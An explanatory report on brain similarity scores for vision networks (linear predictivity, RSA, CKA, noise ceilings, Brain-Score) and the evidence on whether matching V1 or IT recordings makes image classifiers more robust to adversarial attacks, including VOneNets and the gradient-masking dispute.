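# Brain similarity scores as predictors of robustness and alignment in vision models

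## What the similarity scores measure and what they are asked to predict

A brain similarity score measures how closely the internal activity of an artificial neural network matches recorded brain activity for the same images. The networks are vision networks, which pass the pixels of an image through layers of many simple computing units and usually end with a guess at the object in the picture. Neuroscientists began to score them in the early 2010s, in search of a working model of how primates see. The scores have since attracted people who worry about the reliability of AI systems. A vision network can match people at naming objects in ordinary photographs and still misname one after a change to the pixels that no person would notice. Human vision rarely fails like that, so perhaps a network that computes more as the brain does would make fewer of these errors. A much bolder idea is that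 similarity to a human brain might be a sign of human-like goals.

### The ventral stream and how researchers record from it

Object recognition in primates depends largely on the ventral visual stream, a chain of areas that runs from the back of the brain forward along its underside. Signals from the eyes reach primary visual cortex (V1), where most neurons respond to an edge or stripe at one angle in one small part of the view. The signals then pass to V2 and V4, whose neurons respond to textures, curves and parts of shapes, and on to inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to a particular kind of object, such as a face, over a wide range of positions and sizes. In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) write that these areas, together with other parts of the brain, enable us to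 recognise and report objects, but that nobody yet has a complete account of how the neural signals do it.

In monkeys, researchers usually record with electrodes. The data for the first version of Brain-Score, a public library for scoring networks, came from two macaques, each with one electrode array in V4 and two along IT. The monkeys looked at 2,560 greyscale images of 64 different objects pasted at random positions, sizes and angles onto natural backgrounds. Each image was shown about 50 times, for a tenth of a second each time. In their September 2018 preprint, *Brain-Score*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues defined a neuron's response to an image as its average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. The data covered 88 neurons in V4 and 168 in IT.

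Work on mice more often relies on calcium imaging. Researchers give the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when the cell is active, then film the neurons through a microscope. This captures hundreds or thousands of neurons at once but blurs the timing of their individual pulses. Mice see much less sharply than monkeys, and their visual areas do not correspond closely to V4 and IT, so mouse recordings are relevant mainly to early vision.

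Researchers usually record human brain responses with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) used scans of 24 volunteers who had looked at 62 images of faces, objects and places. Each voxel was 2 millimetres across, large enough to hold hundreds of thousands of neurons. An fMRI response is therefore a slow average over many neurons, whereas an electrode records one cell or a few. Comparing a raw score based on one kind of recording with a raw score based on the other therefore tells you little.

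### Three ways to score a match

The comparison uses two tables built from the same *n* images. Table X contains a network's activity, with a row for each image and a column for each unit in one layer. Table Y contains the brain recordings, with the same rows and a column for each neuron or voxel. Someone has to choose which layer to compare with which brain area, and Brain-Score requires whoever submits a network to commit to a choice.

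The columns of the two tables can't be matched directly, because nobody knows which unit corresponds to which neuron and the tables seldom have the same number of columns. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini described this correspondence problem in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), and each measure below is a way around it.

Linear predictivity leaves the matching to a regression. For each neuron, the researcher looks for a weighted sum of the network's *p* units that reproduces the neuron's responses:

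ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ + b

Here x₁ to xₚ are the activities of the units for an image, the w's are weights, b is a constant and ŷ is the predicted response. The researcher fits the weights on some of the images, predicts the responses to the rest, and computes the Pearson correlation between predicted and recorded responses. In the 2018 version of Brain-Score, the score for a brain area is the median correlation over its neurons, averaged over several ways of splitting the images.

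The held-out images are essential because a layer with as many independent units as there are images can reproduce any set of responses exactly, noise included, and large layers have far more units than that. Researchers also constrain the regression. Schrimpf and colleagues reduced each layer to 1,000 components, then used partial least squares regression, which fitted the responses using only 25 combinations of those components. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, is a common alternative. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) applies it to both human fMRI and macaque electrode data, choosing the strength of the penalty separately for each voxel and neuron from 21 candidates.

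Representational similarity analysis (RSA) drops the search for matching columns and compares distances between images instead. The recipe in Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, starts by treating an image's row in the table as a point in space. For every pair of images, compute the distance between their points. The Euclidean distance between images i and j in the network is

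d(i, j) = √[(xᵢ₁ − xⱼ₁)² + (xᵢ₂ − xⱼ₂)² + … + (xᵢₚ − xⱼₚ)²]

Another common distance is one minus the correlation between the two rows. With *n* images there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 62 images in the study by Storrs and colleagues gave 1,891 distances. Researchers compute distances for the brain in the same way, then correlate the two lists. Nili and colleagues recommend a rank correlation, such as Spearman's, because there is rarely good reason to expect distances in a network to be proportional to distances in a brain measurement such as blood oxygen. It is safer to expect only that the pairs come in the same order.

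Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares images pair by pair, with similarities in place of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing one network with another, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, still counts it among the most widely used measures for that job. First subtract from each column its average over the images, which is the centring. The similarity of two images is then the dot product of their rows: multiply the entries column by column and add up. CKA treats the network's whole table of similarities as one long list of numbers, does the same for the brain, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For this linear version the calculation reduces to

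CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where Yᵀ is Y with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

What most distinguishes these measures is the set of changes to the network's activity that leave the score alone.

| Change to the network's activity | Linear predictivity | RSA (Euclidean distance, Spearman) | Linear CKA |
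|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to a unit | same | same | same |
| Reorder, rotate or reflect the axes (orthogonal transformation) | same | same | same |
| Multiply every unit by the same positive number | same | same | same |
| Stretch some directions more than others (any other invertible linear transformation) | same | can change | can change |

The entries for linear predictivity hold exactly for plain regression, but penalizing the weights or first keeping only the largest components makes the method somewhat sensitive to stretching. Linear predictivity also works in only one direction, predicting brain responses from network features. A network can therefore have many features the brain lacks without lowering its score, given enough images to fit the weights. RSA and CKA give the same score in either direction.

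Kornblith and colleagues prefer a similarity measure that is sensitive to stretching of a layer's activity, though they accept that the next layer's weights can undo the stretch and leave the network's output unchanged. They argue that the scale of the activity seems to carry information, because it affects how a network learns and because networks trained from different random starting points end up with similar dominant directions. They also prove that any measure unaffected by all invertible linear transformations gives the same result for every representation with at least as many independent units as images. Linear predictivity avoids that particular problem because it is scored on held-out images.

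### The same data under each measure

To see the difference, suppose a network layer has two units, the recordings cover two neurons, and there are four images.

| Image | Network | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| C | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| D | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |

For example, the first number might indicate whether the picture contains an animal, and the second whether it shows an outdoor scene. The network and the brain would both encode both features, but the outdoor scene would affect the network's response more, while the animal would affect the brain's response more.

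We compute linear predictivity by holding out each image in turn, starting with D. Image A fixes the constant at 0 for both neurons. Image B fixes the weights on the first unit at 2 for the first neuron and 0 for the second. Image C fixes the weights on the second unit at 0 for the first neuron and ½ for the second. The network's response to D is (1, 2), so the predicted response is 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2 for the first neuron and 0 × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1 for the second. This exactly matches the recorded response of (2, 1). The predictions are also exact when A, B or C is held out, so the correlation between predicted and recorded responses is 1.

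For RSA, list the six distances and rank them from smallest to largest. Tied distances share the average of the ranks they occupy.

| Pair | Network distance | Rank | Brain distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| A–C | 2 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A–D | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 5.5 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 5.5 |
| B–C | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 5.5 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 5.5 |
| B–D | 2 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C–D | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

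The average rank is 3.5. Subtracting this from each rank gives −2, 0, 2, 2, 0, −2 for the network and 0, −2, 2, 2, −2, 0 for the brain. The products of the paired values add up to 0 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8, and the squares in each list add up to 16. Spearman's correlation is therefore 8 / √(16 × 16) = 0.5.

Even within RSA, the score depends on the choice of correlation. The Pearson correlation of the same raw distances is about −0.16, because it reflects how small the gap between 2 and 2.24 is, which ranks do not reflect. Kendall's τ_A, which Nili and colleagues recommend when a model predicts ties, compares the six distances in 15 pairs. Eight pairs have the same order in both systems, four have opposite orders and three are ties, so the score is (8 − 4) / 15, or about 0.27.

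For CKA, centre the columns first. The network's averages are 0.5 and 1, and the brain's are 1 and 0.5, which leaves:

| Image | Network, centred | Brain, centred |
|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.5, −1) | (−1, −0.5) |
| B | (0.5, −1) | (1, −0.5) |
| C | (−0.5, 1) | (−1, 0.5) |
| D | (0.5, 1) | (1, 0.5) |

Each entry of YᵀX is the product of one neuron's column and one unit's column, summed over the images. The first neuron with the first unit gives 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the second neuron with the second unit also gives 2. The first neuron with the second unit gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, and the second neuron with the first unit gives 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0. So ‖YᵀX‖² = 2² + 0² + 0² + 2² = 8.

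The denominator is ‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖. XᵀX has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ‖XᵀX‖ = √(1² + 4²) = √17. YᵀY has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so ‖YᵀY‖ is also √17. CKA is therefore 8 / (√17 × √17) = 8/17, or about 0.47.

Depending on the measure, the same four images give a perfect match, a middling one, or a slightly negative one. The scores differ because the network contains everything needed to reconstruct the brain's responses but gives the features different prominence than the brain does. Storrs and colleagues call this having "the right features in the wrong proportions". Measures disagree in similar ways on real data, so a report that one network is "more brain-like" than another needs to name the measure it used.

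### The noise ceiling

A neuron that sees the same picture twice does not respond identically twice, so even a perfect model of the neuron would fall short of a correlation of 1. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach, given the noise in the recordings. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the formula for the usual simple case, in which the true response is the same every time and independent noise comes on top:

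noise ceiling = √[σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₙ²/k)]

Here σₛ² is the variance of the true response across images, σₙ² is the noise variance, and k is the number of times each image appeared. If the noise variance is four times the signal variance, one presentation gives a ceiling of √(1/5), about 0.45. Four presentations raise it to 0.71 and fifty to 0.96.

Researchers can't observe the true response, so they estimate the ceiling from the repetitions. A common method splits the presentations into two halves, averages each half, and correlates the averages across images. If that correlation is r, the estimated ceiling is √[2r / (1 + r)], where the 2 and the (1 + r) correct for each half having only half the data. In the example with four presentations, the halves would correlate at 1/3, so the estimated ceiling is √(1/2), or 0.71, as before. Researchers then commonly divide the raw score by the ceiling,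 so a raw correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.6 / 0.71, or about 0.85.

RSA needs a different estimate because the comparison is usually between people. Nili and colleagues get an upper bound on the ceiling by correlating each person's distances with the average over everyone, and a lower bound by leaving that person out of the average. In the human IT data that Storrs and colleagues used, the squared correlation at the ceiling was only about 0.16 (a correlation of 0.4). A network that correlated at 0.3 with those data would still account for 0.09 / 0.16, or 56 per cent, of the variance that any model could explain.

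The ceiling estimates are also flawed. Maier and colleagues analyzed four common estimators mathematically, checked the results against simulations and compared them with fMRI and EEG data (EEG records electrical activity through the scalp). They found that existing methods underestimate the ceiling, each in different circumstances. One popular estimator, for instance, measures noise by the spread between repetitions. If a person's state changes during the session and the true response shifts with it, the estimator counts that shift as noise too. A ceiling that is too low makes the corrected score too high. In the example above, estimating the ceiling at 0.65 when it is really 0.71 would raise the corrected score from 0.85 to 0.92. Because this error affects every network tested on the same recordings, it distorts comparisons between data sets more than rankings within one.

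### The Brain-Score library

The first Brain-Score was the plain average of three numbers: linear predictivity for V4, linear predictivity for IT, and a behavioural score. For the behavioural score, 1,472 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an image for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects it had contained. A network scored well if it tended to make errors on the same images, and with the same wrong options, as people did. Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, tended to have higher Brain-Scores, but that the link became weak once accuracy passed about 70 per cent. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found across three benchmarks that similarity to primates has levelled off, and in some cases fallen, as networks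 reach human or superhuman accuracy.

The library has since grown. According to MIT Quest for Intelligence's *Brain-Score* page, it is a joint project with the Swiss university EPFL and now covers language models too. When Hoak, Li and McDaniel used it for *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (January 2026), it documented scores for 434 vision models and supplied 106 benchmarks, each a fixed pairing of a data set with a measure. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) work at a similar scale in *scaling brain models*, comparing more than 600 models on eight data sets from four kinds of recording.

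Those 106 benchmarks fall into neural, behavioural and engineering groups. Only the neural benchmarks compare a network with recorded brain activity. The engineering benchmarks include accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise unusual images, which is itself a measure of robustness. If an average over all three groups predicts robustness, that is partly because the average already includes it.

### Attacks, unfamiliar images and human-like mistakes

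An adversarial attack is a deliberate search for a small change to an image that makes a network get it wrong. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, and L for the loss, the quantity that training pushes down and that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes

L(x + δ, y)

as large as possible while no pixel value changes by more than epsilon (ε). Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an epsilon of 1/255 allows a shift of one step. Some studies limit the overall size of the change instead, measured as a Euclidean distance, and the two kinds of epsilon are not interchangeable. Robust accuracy is the share of images a network still classifies correctly under attack. It falls as epsilon grows, so the figure needs its epsilon beside it.

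Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack. It uses the gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that raises the loss fastest, and repeats one step many times:

x_next = clip[x_now + α × sign(gradient of L at x_now)]

Each pixel moves by a small amount α in the harmful direction. The clip operation then brings back within limits any pixel that is more than ε from its original value or outside the range of valid colours. Adversarial training uses the same procedure as a defence by training the network, at each stage, on images that have just been attacked.

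A weak network can look robust because its gradients give PGD no useful direction to follow, a defect called gradient masking. For example, if a network begins by rounding its inputs coarsely, a tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then fails, but damaging images still exist within epsilon of the original, and an attacker with another method can find them.

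AutoAttack was designed largely to catch such cases. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their step size automatically and optimize different losses; FAB, which searches for the smallest change that flips the answer; and Square, which tries random square patches without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Hoak and colleagues call AutoAttack the de facto standard for measuring robustness. Results based on PGD alone are less trustworthy, especially if the network contains unusual components.

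People hope that brain-like networks will be robust to attackers and will also behave sensibly on unfamiliar images. Out-of-distribution accuracy measures the latter. It is a classifier's accuracy on kinds of image unlike those it was trained on. For example, a network trained on photographs may have to name objects in sketches, silhouettes or cartoons. This test involves no adversary, and an attack with a tiny epsilon can completely defeat a network that does well on sketches.

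High accuracy on sketches does not show that a network sees them as people do, either. For that, researchers look at the mistakes. Error consistency is agreement with humans on which images are misclassified, beyond chance. Let c be the share of images on which the network and a person are both right or both wrong, and let e be the share one would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. Then

error consistency = (c − e) / (1 − e)

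Suppose both are right on 80 per cent of images. If their mistakes were unrelated, their expected agreement would be e = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they agree on 84 per cent of images, error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. If they never fail on the same image, they agree on only 60 per cent and error consistency is −0.25, although their accuracy is the same.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

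Much of this literature calls what the scores measure "alignment", which can be confusing. Representational alignment, the subject of *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), is the similarity between the internal representations of two systems, which may be two brains, two networks or one of each. In AI safety, alignment usually means that an AI system's goals agree with what people want. A goal here means what a system's choices tend to bring about across situations, which is different from what the system can represent.

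With that distinction in place, there are three claims to test:

1. Across networks, a higher brain similarity score goes with greater robustness or more human-like generalisation.
2. Raising a network's brain similarity score causes it to become more robust, or to generalise more as people do.
3. A network's brain similarity score is evidence about its goals.

Researchers test the correlation by scoring many networks, attacking them all, and measuring how well the scores predict robust accuracy. They usually report R², the share of the variation in robust accuracy that a straight-line fit to the scores explains. A correlation of 0.3 gives an R² of only 0.09. The scores might not predict robust accuracy well, because they are based on the images that the animals or people saw, while robust accuracy depends on the worst image within epsilon of each test image. Nobody has recorded brain responses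 to those worst-case images.

Even a strong correlation would leave the causal claim open, because some training method might raise both the score and the robustness without either affecting the other. Testing the causal claim requires training one network to match brain recordings and an otherwise identical one without them, then attacking both. A good experiment also trains a third network to match an equally demanding target that does not come from a brain, since almost any additional task can change how a network behaves. The causal claim could also hold without a correlation across existing networks, if their scores differ for reasons unrelated to robustness. Schrimpf and colleagues, who created Brain-Score, promised neither a correlation nor a causal effect. They presented it as a benchmark for the brain sciences and said they did not claim it would automatically produce better models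 for machine learning.

The claim about goals requires far more of the score than the other two claims do. Two household robots could share the same vision layers, with one built to put glasses away and the other to smash them. Brain similarity scores recorded from those layers would be identical. Networks can also produce nearly the same outputs from very different internal representations. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) adjusted the weights of trained vision networks so that the outputs barely changed, while the internal representations moved further from the originals than those of separately trained networks with different designs.

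## Primary visual cortex: networks that predict V1 responses better

The first strong evidence that brain similarity scores predict robustness came from V1. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques et al., 2020) measured how well each of 30 image classifiers predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 to 450 images of textures and noise. It then tested every network with white-box PGD attacks, in which the attacker knows all the weights and can compute the gradients. The share of V1 variance that a network explained correlated at 0.85 with its accuracy under attack (R² = 0.72).

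Three of the 30 networks were adversarially trained, and these explained more V1 variance than any of the others. Without them the correlation fell to 0.73, so they accounted for only part of it. Better general classification accuracy doesn't explain the correlation either, because dividing each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean images raised it to 0.94.

The attacks were extremely weak, though. Epsilon was 1/1020, a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale, so saving the attacked image in an ordinary file would round the change away. The average also included attacks of similar strength under two other measures of size. Dapello and colleagues chose this strength because ordinary networks vary in how well they withstand it. With attacks four times stronger, the correlation was still 0.82, but ordinary networks fail on nearly every image at that strength, so the three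 adversarially trained networks probably account for most of the remaining variation in accuracy.

### A simulated V1 at the front of the network

Dapello and colleagues next tested whether building a model of V1 into a network would make the network more robust. They replaced the first block of an existing convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, with a fixed V1 model called the VOneBlock. They named the resulting family of networks VOneNets.

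The VOneBlock starts with 512 Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges:

g(x, y) = exp[−x′²/(2a²) − y′²/(2b²)] × cos(2πfx′ + φ)

Here x′ and y′ are positions across and along the stripes, a and b set the size of the patch, f is the spatial frequency (how tightly packed the stripes are), and φ shifts the stripes sideways. Multiplying the filter by a piece of the image, pixel by pixel, and summing the products gives a large number wherever the image contains an edge or stripe of matching angle and width. The VOneBlock draws the angles, frequencies and sizes at random from distributions that physiologists measured in primate V1.

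Half of the filters then feed simple cells, which keep positive outputs and set negative ones to zero. The other half feed complex cells. Each complex cell combines the squared outputs (u² + v²) of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, so it responds about equally wherever a stripe falls within its patch.

The last stage of the VOneBlock adds noise to imitate real V1 neurons, whose spike counts over repeated viewings of an image have a variance roughly equal to their mean. It rescales the activations so that the average response is 0.324 spikes, the figure for V1 neurons over 25 milliseconds, and then adds Gaussian noise with variance equal to the activation. For an average unit, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324, or about 0.57, which is larger than the response itself. The network draws fresh noise for every image, both in training and in use.

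The rest of the network learns to classify ImageNet photographs in the usual way, without training on adversarial images. The VOneBlock explained 37.5 per cent of the variance in the V1 data, more than any ordinary network in the comparison and about as much as the adversarially trained networks.

Adding a VOneBlock to ResNet50, a standard 50-layer classifier, raised its average accuracy over six attacks from 16.4 to 51.1 per cent. Three of the attacks were at the strength described above and three were at four times that strength. An adversarially trained ResNet50 averaged 52.3 per cent, but it lost 13.2 points of accuracy on clean images, compared with 3.9 for the version with a VOneBlock. The VOneBlock also made two other base networks more robust.

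Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, retested a slightly modified VOneNet over a wider range of strengths, with these results:

| Epsilon | ResNet50, robust accuracy (%) | VOneResNet50, robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1020 | 23.4 | 62.6 |
| 1/255 | 0.4 | 30.4 |
| 4/255 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 16/255 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

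The protection is substantial up to one step of pixel value and almost gone at four.

### How much of the gain comes from noise

To find out which parts of the VOneBlock mattered, Dapello and colleagues removed or altered them one at a time and retrained the network. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the complete VOneResNet50. Corrupted images are photographs with blur, snow, static and similar damage.

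| Change to the VOneBlock | Under attack | Corrupted images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter properties drawn uniformly, ignoring the V1 data | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| No high-frequency filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No low-frequency filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

The whole VOneBlock had added 34.7 points under attack, and removing the noise took away 30.6 of them. But when Dapello and colleagues added the same noise to the first block of a plain ResNet50, they got less than half of the VOneBlock's total improvement across attacks and corruptions. When they switched the noise off during the attack in a network trained with it, over half of the gain in robust accuracy remained, so training with noise had evidently pushed the later layers towards more stable features.

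Noise and adversarial training seem to protect a network in different ways. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) examined the internal responses a network produces for one image and slightly altered versions of it. Adversarial training keeps these responses close together. Noise spreads them out, but a small attack then shifts the response no further than noise already does on a clean image, and the later layers have learned to tolerate shifts of that size.

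The first row of the table weakens the case that closeness to V1 improves robustness, because ignoring the measured distributions made no detectable difference under attack. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, did find a benefit from the biological distributions. In a VOneNet without noise, uniform sampling reduced accuracy on corrupted images by 8.72 per cent in relative terms. But they ran no adversarial attacks, so "robustness" in their title refers to corruptions such as blur and static.

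### The dispute over gradient masking

A defence that depends on noise may mask gradients, because the attacker gets a different gradient at each attempt and successive steps may partly cancel out. Hoak and colleagues raised this concern about VOneNets. They had to drop all seven VOneNets from their comparison, leaving 144 networks, because AutoAttack would not run on them. They attributed this failure to "gradient alteration or masking" and suggested that earlier work could have overestimated the robustness of VOneNets.

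Dapello and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They wrote the noise as a formula applied to a separate random draw, which lets gradients pass through it to the pixels. They also averaged ten gradients at each step of PGD. In their two standard checks, accuracy fell steadily to zero as epsilon grew, and an attack with many steps did more damage than one with a single step, as expected if the gradients were useful. They revised their preprint in October 2020 to add further controls. Piper and colleagues later found that the attack stopped getting stronger after roughly 32 steps, and they used 64.

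If an attack fails to run, it produces no measure of robust accuracy, and the failure may only mean that the software and the network were incompatible. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) explains that AutoAttack was meant for deterministic networks. It can attack noisy networks if it averages gradients, but it is then much weaker than attacks designed for noisy networks. One reason is that it usually stops attacking an image after the network misclassifies it once, and a noisy network may classify the same image correctly on the next try.

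Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, did run AutoAttack on VOneNets, using its option for networks with random components. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, their VOneNet kept 27.6 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at an epsilon of 8/255, but only 9.5 per cent under PGD with averaged gradients. An adversarially trained network kept 31.5 per cent under the same PGD attack. With the noise removed, the VOneNet's accuracy under AutoAttack was zero. AutoAttack is usually the stricter test, but it was more lenient here, so it might have overstated the VOneNets' robustness if it had run for Hoak and colleagues. Su and Kempe call the remaining robustness slight but genuine. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10 per cent, so I would put more weight on the gains at small epsilon.

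The suspicion was still reasonable. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers with an added front stage that lets gradients through. One of them kept 88 per cent accuracy under standard PGD but fell to 0 per cent under an attack adapted to the front stage. VOneNets don't show that pattern, because PGD does defeat them once epsilon is large enough. Their published figures are still best read as upper limits, since a better attack could lower them.

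Su and Kempe also replaced the VOneBlock with a scattering transform, a fixed set of mathematical filters not based on monkey recordings, and added plain Gaussian noise. The best version kept 24.8 per cent accuracy under PGD, but it scored 46.1 per cent on clean images, compared with 58.7 per cent for the VOneNet. Fixed random filters with V1-style noise kept almost no accuracy under PGD. Suitable filters combined with noise can evidently provide robustness without being modelled on V1.

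### Adversarial training improves the match to V1

Other work has started with networks trained to be robust and measured their V1 scores. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) compared 26 ordinary networks with 14 trained to resist attacks. The recordings covered 166 macaque V1 neurons and 6,250 images. Across the 40 networks, linear predictivity for V1 correlated at 0.77 with accuracy under the same very weak attacks that Dapello and colleagues had used. For both ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, the adversarially trained version predicted V1 significantly better than the ordinary one.

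Kong and colleagues looked for an explanation in the eigenspectrum, which describes how response variance is spread over dimensions. Principal component analysis of a brain area's or network layer's responses to many images finds the direction in which the responses vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The eigenspectrum is the list of those variances. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) found that the variance of the nth component in mouse V1 fell as 1/n. More generally, it may fall as 1/n^α, where a larger α means faster decay. The thousandth component has a thousandth of the variance of the first if α is 1, and about a thirtieth if α is 0.5.

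Slow decay suggests fragility because later components carry finer detail, and responses to fine detail change quickly as the image changes. Suppose images can vary in d independent ways. The number of distinct patterns up to frequency k grows roughly as k^d, so the nth component has a frequency of about n^(1/d). A tiny change to the image shifts the response along that component, and the square of the shift is proportional to variance times frequency squared:

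n^(−α) × n^(2/d)

This total stays finite as more components are added only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d. For natural images d is large, so the threshold is only slightly above 1. Below it, an invisible change to the image could in principle cause an unlimited change in the response. A real network has finitely many units, so the change is always limited, but slow decay still allows it to be large.

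Kong and colleagues estimated α for macaque V1 at slightly above 1. In the networks it was well below 1, and adversarial training raised it only a little. Across all 40 networks, the correlation between α and accuracy under attack was only 0.36. It fell to 0.16 and was not significant when they used ridge regression to choose which layer of each network to examine.

*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* later re-estimated the mouse spectrum and found that its later components fall off faster than 1/n. This is consistent with the smoothness argument, but it makes an exponent of exactly 1 a doubtful target. *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* (2022) forced networks to adopt various exponents. In fully connected networks, values of 2 to 3 gave more robustness than the supposedly brain-like value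 of 1, while in convolutional networks the best value depended on the task.

Spatial frequency gives a more concrete account of what adversarial training changes. Kong and colleagues showed each network 1,000 Gabor patches, noted which frequency each unit preferred, and compared these preferences with published measurements from 101 macaque V1 cells, only four of which preferred the highest band. Their score is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Adversarial training raised it from 0.763 to 0.817 in ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 in ResNet-18. These changes are small given that the score varied by 0.03 to 0.04 between simulated experiments. Many units in the robust networks also still preferred very fine stripes. Across the 40 networks, the score correlated at 0.54 with accuracy under attack.

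### Why a better V1 match need not bring robustness

Comparing two versions of one architecture provides good evidence that adversarial training improves the match to V1, but it doesn't show whether improving the match by other means would make a network more robust. Adversarial training may make a network rely less on fine patterns, which V1 also largely ignores, while changing other things that matter more for robustness and that the V1 score doesn't measure. In that case, raising the score another way might do little for robustness.

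Several results show that V1 predictivity and robustness do not always rise together. Kong and colleagues found that V1 predictivity stopped rising once the changes used in adversarial training reached a Euclidean size of 0.5. The VOneNets with and without noise explained nearly the same amount of V1 variance, although their accuracy under attack differed by 30 points. Dapello and colleagues wrote that the relationship was "far from resolved".

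In another case, Piper and colleagues put a simulated retina and thalamus, the stages before V1, in front of the VOneBlock. The new network explained slightly less V1 variance than the VOneNet (0.364 against 0.375) but was more accurate under attack at an epsilon of 1/255 (38.8 per cent against 30.4). It matched V1 better on a different benchmark, which compares properties such as the size of the area each neuron responds to. But when they removed the VOneBlock and kept the earlier stages with their noise, average accuracy under the weaker attacks fell only from 53.8 to 51.8 per cent.

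## Fine-tuning a network to match macaque inferior temporal cortex

The V1 experiments left open whether raising a network's brain similarity score makes it more robust. A more direct test is to fine-tune a trained network so that its internal activity better matches brain recordings, then check whether it becomes harder to attack. Dapello, Kar and colleagues ran this test with IT recordings in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (2023; preprint July 2022). They chose IT because its activity predicts very accurately which objects a primate will recognise, so a network that copied it might also gain some of the reliability of primate vision.

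### The recordings and the loss

The data came from electrode arrays implanted long-term in the IT cortex of six rhesus macaques. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) describes the training images shown to the monkeys as computer-generated pictures of single objects from ten categories, such as bears, elephants and faces.

The network was CORnet-S, a fairly small convolutional network with recurrent connections, which feed a stage's output back into the same stage. Its designers named its four stages after V1, V2, V4 and IT, so there was little doubt about which layer to compare with the recordings. It had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Dapello and colleagues then fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued its training with a new objective, and let the weights change in every layer:

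total loss = classification loss + w × log-CKA loss

The log-CKA loss uses the logarithm of a CKA score, which measures how similar the network's "IT" layer is to the macaque recordings for the same images. The loss falls as the two become more similar, and w sets how much it counts relative to classification. At each step, the network processes a batch of images, and the program computes CKA between the network's activity and the monkeys', then uses the gradient of the total loss to adjust each weight. The classification term stops the network from losing its ability to classify objects as it is trained to match IT.

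CKA puts pressure on the network where linear predictivity would put none. In the four-image example from the start of this report, the network responded too weakly to animals and too strongly to outdoor scenes, but linear predictivity was already perfect, so a loss based on it would have changed nothing. If the network doubles its response to animals, CKA rises from 0.47 to

4 × (2² + 1²) / (√17 × √(2⁴ + 16)) = 20 / (√17 × √32) ≈ 0.86

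and if it also halves its response to outdoor scenes, CKA reaches 1.

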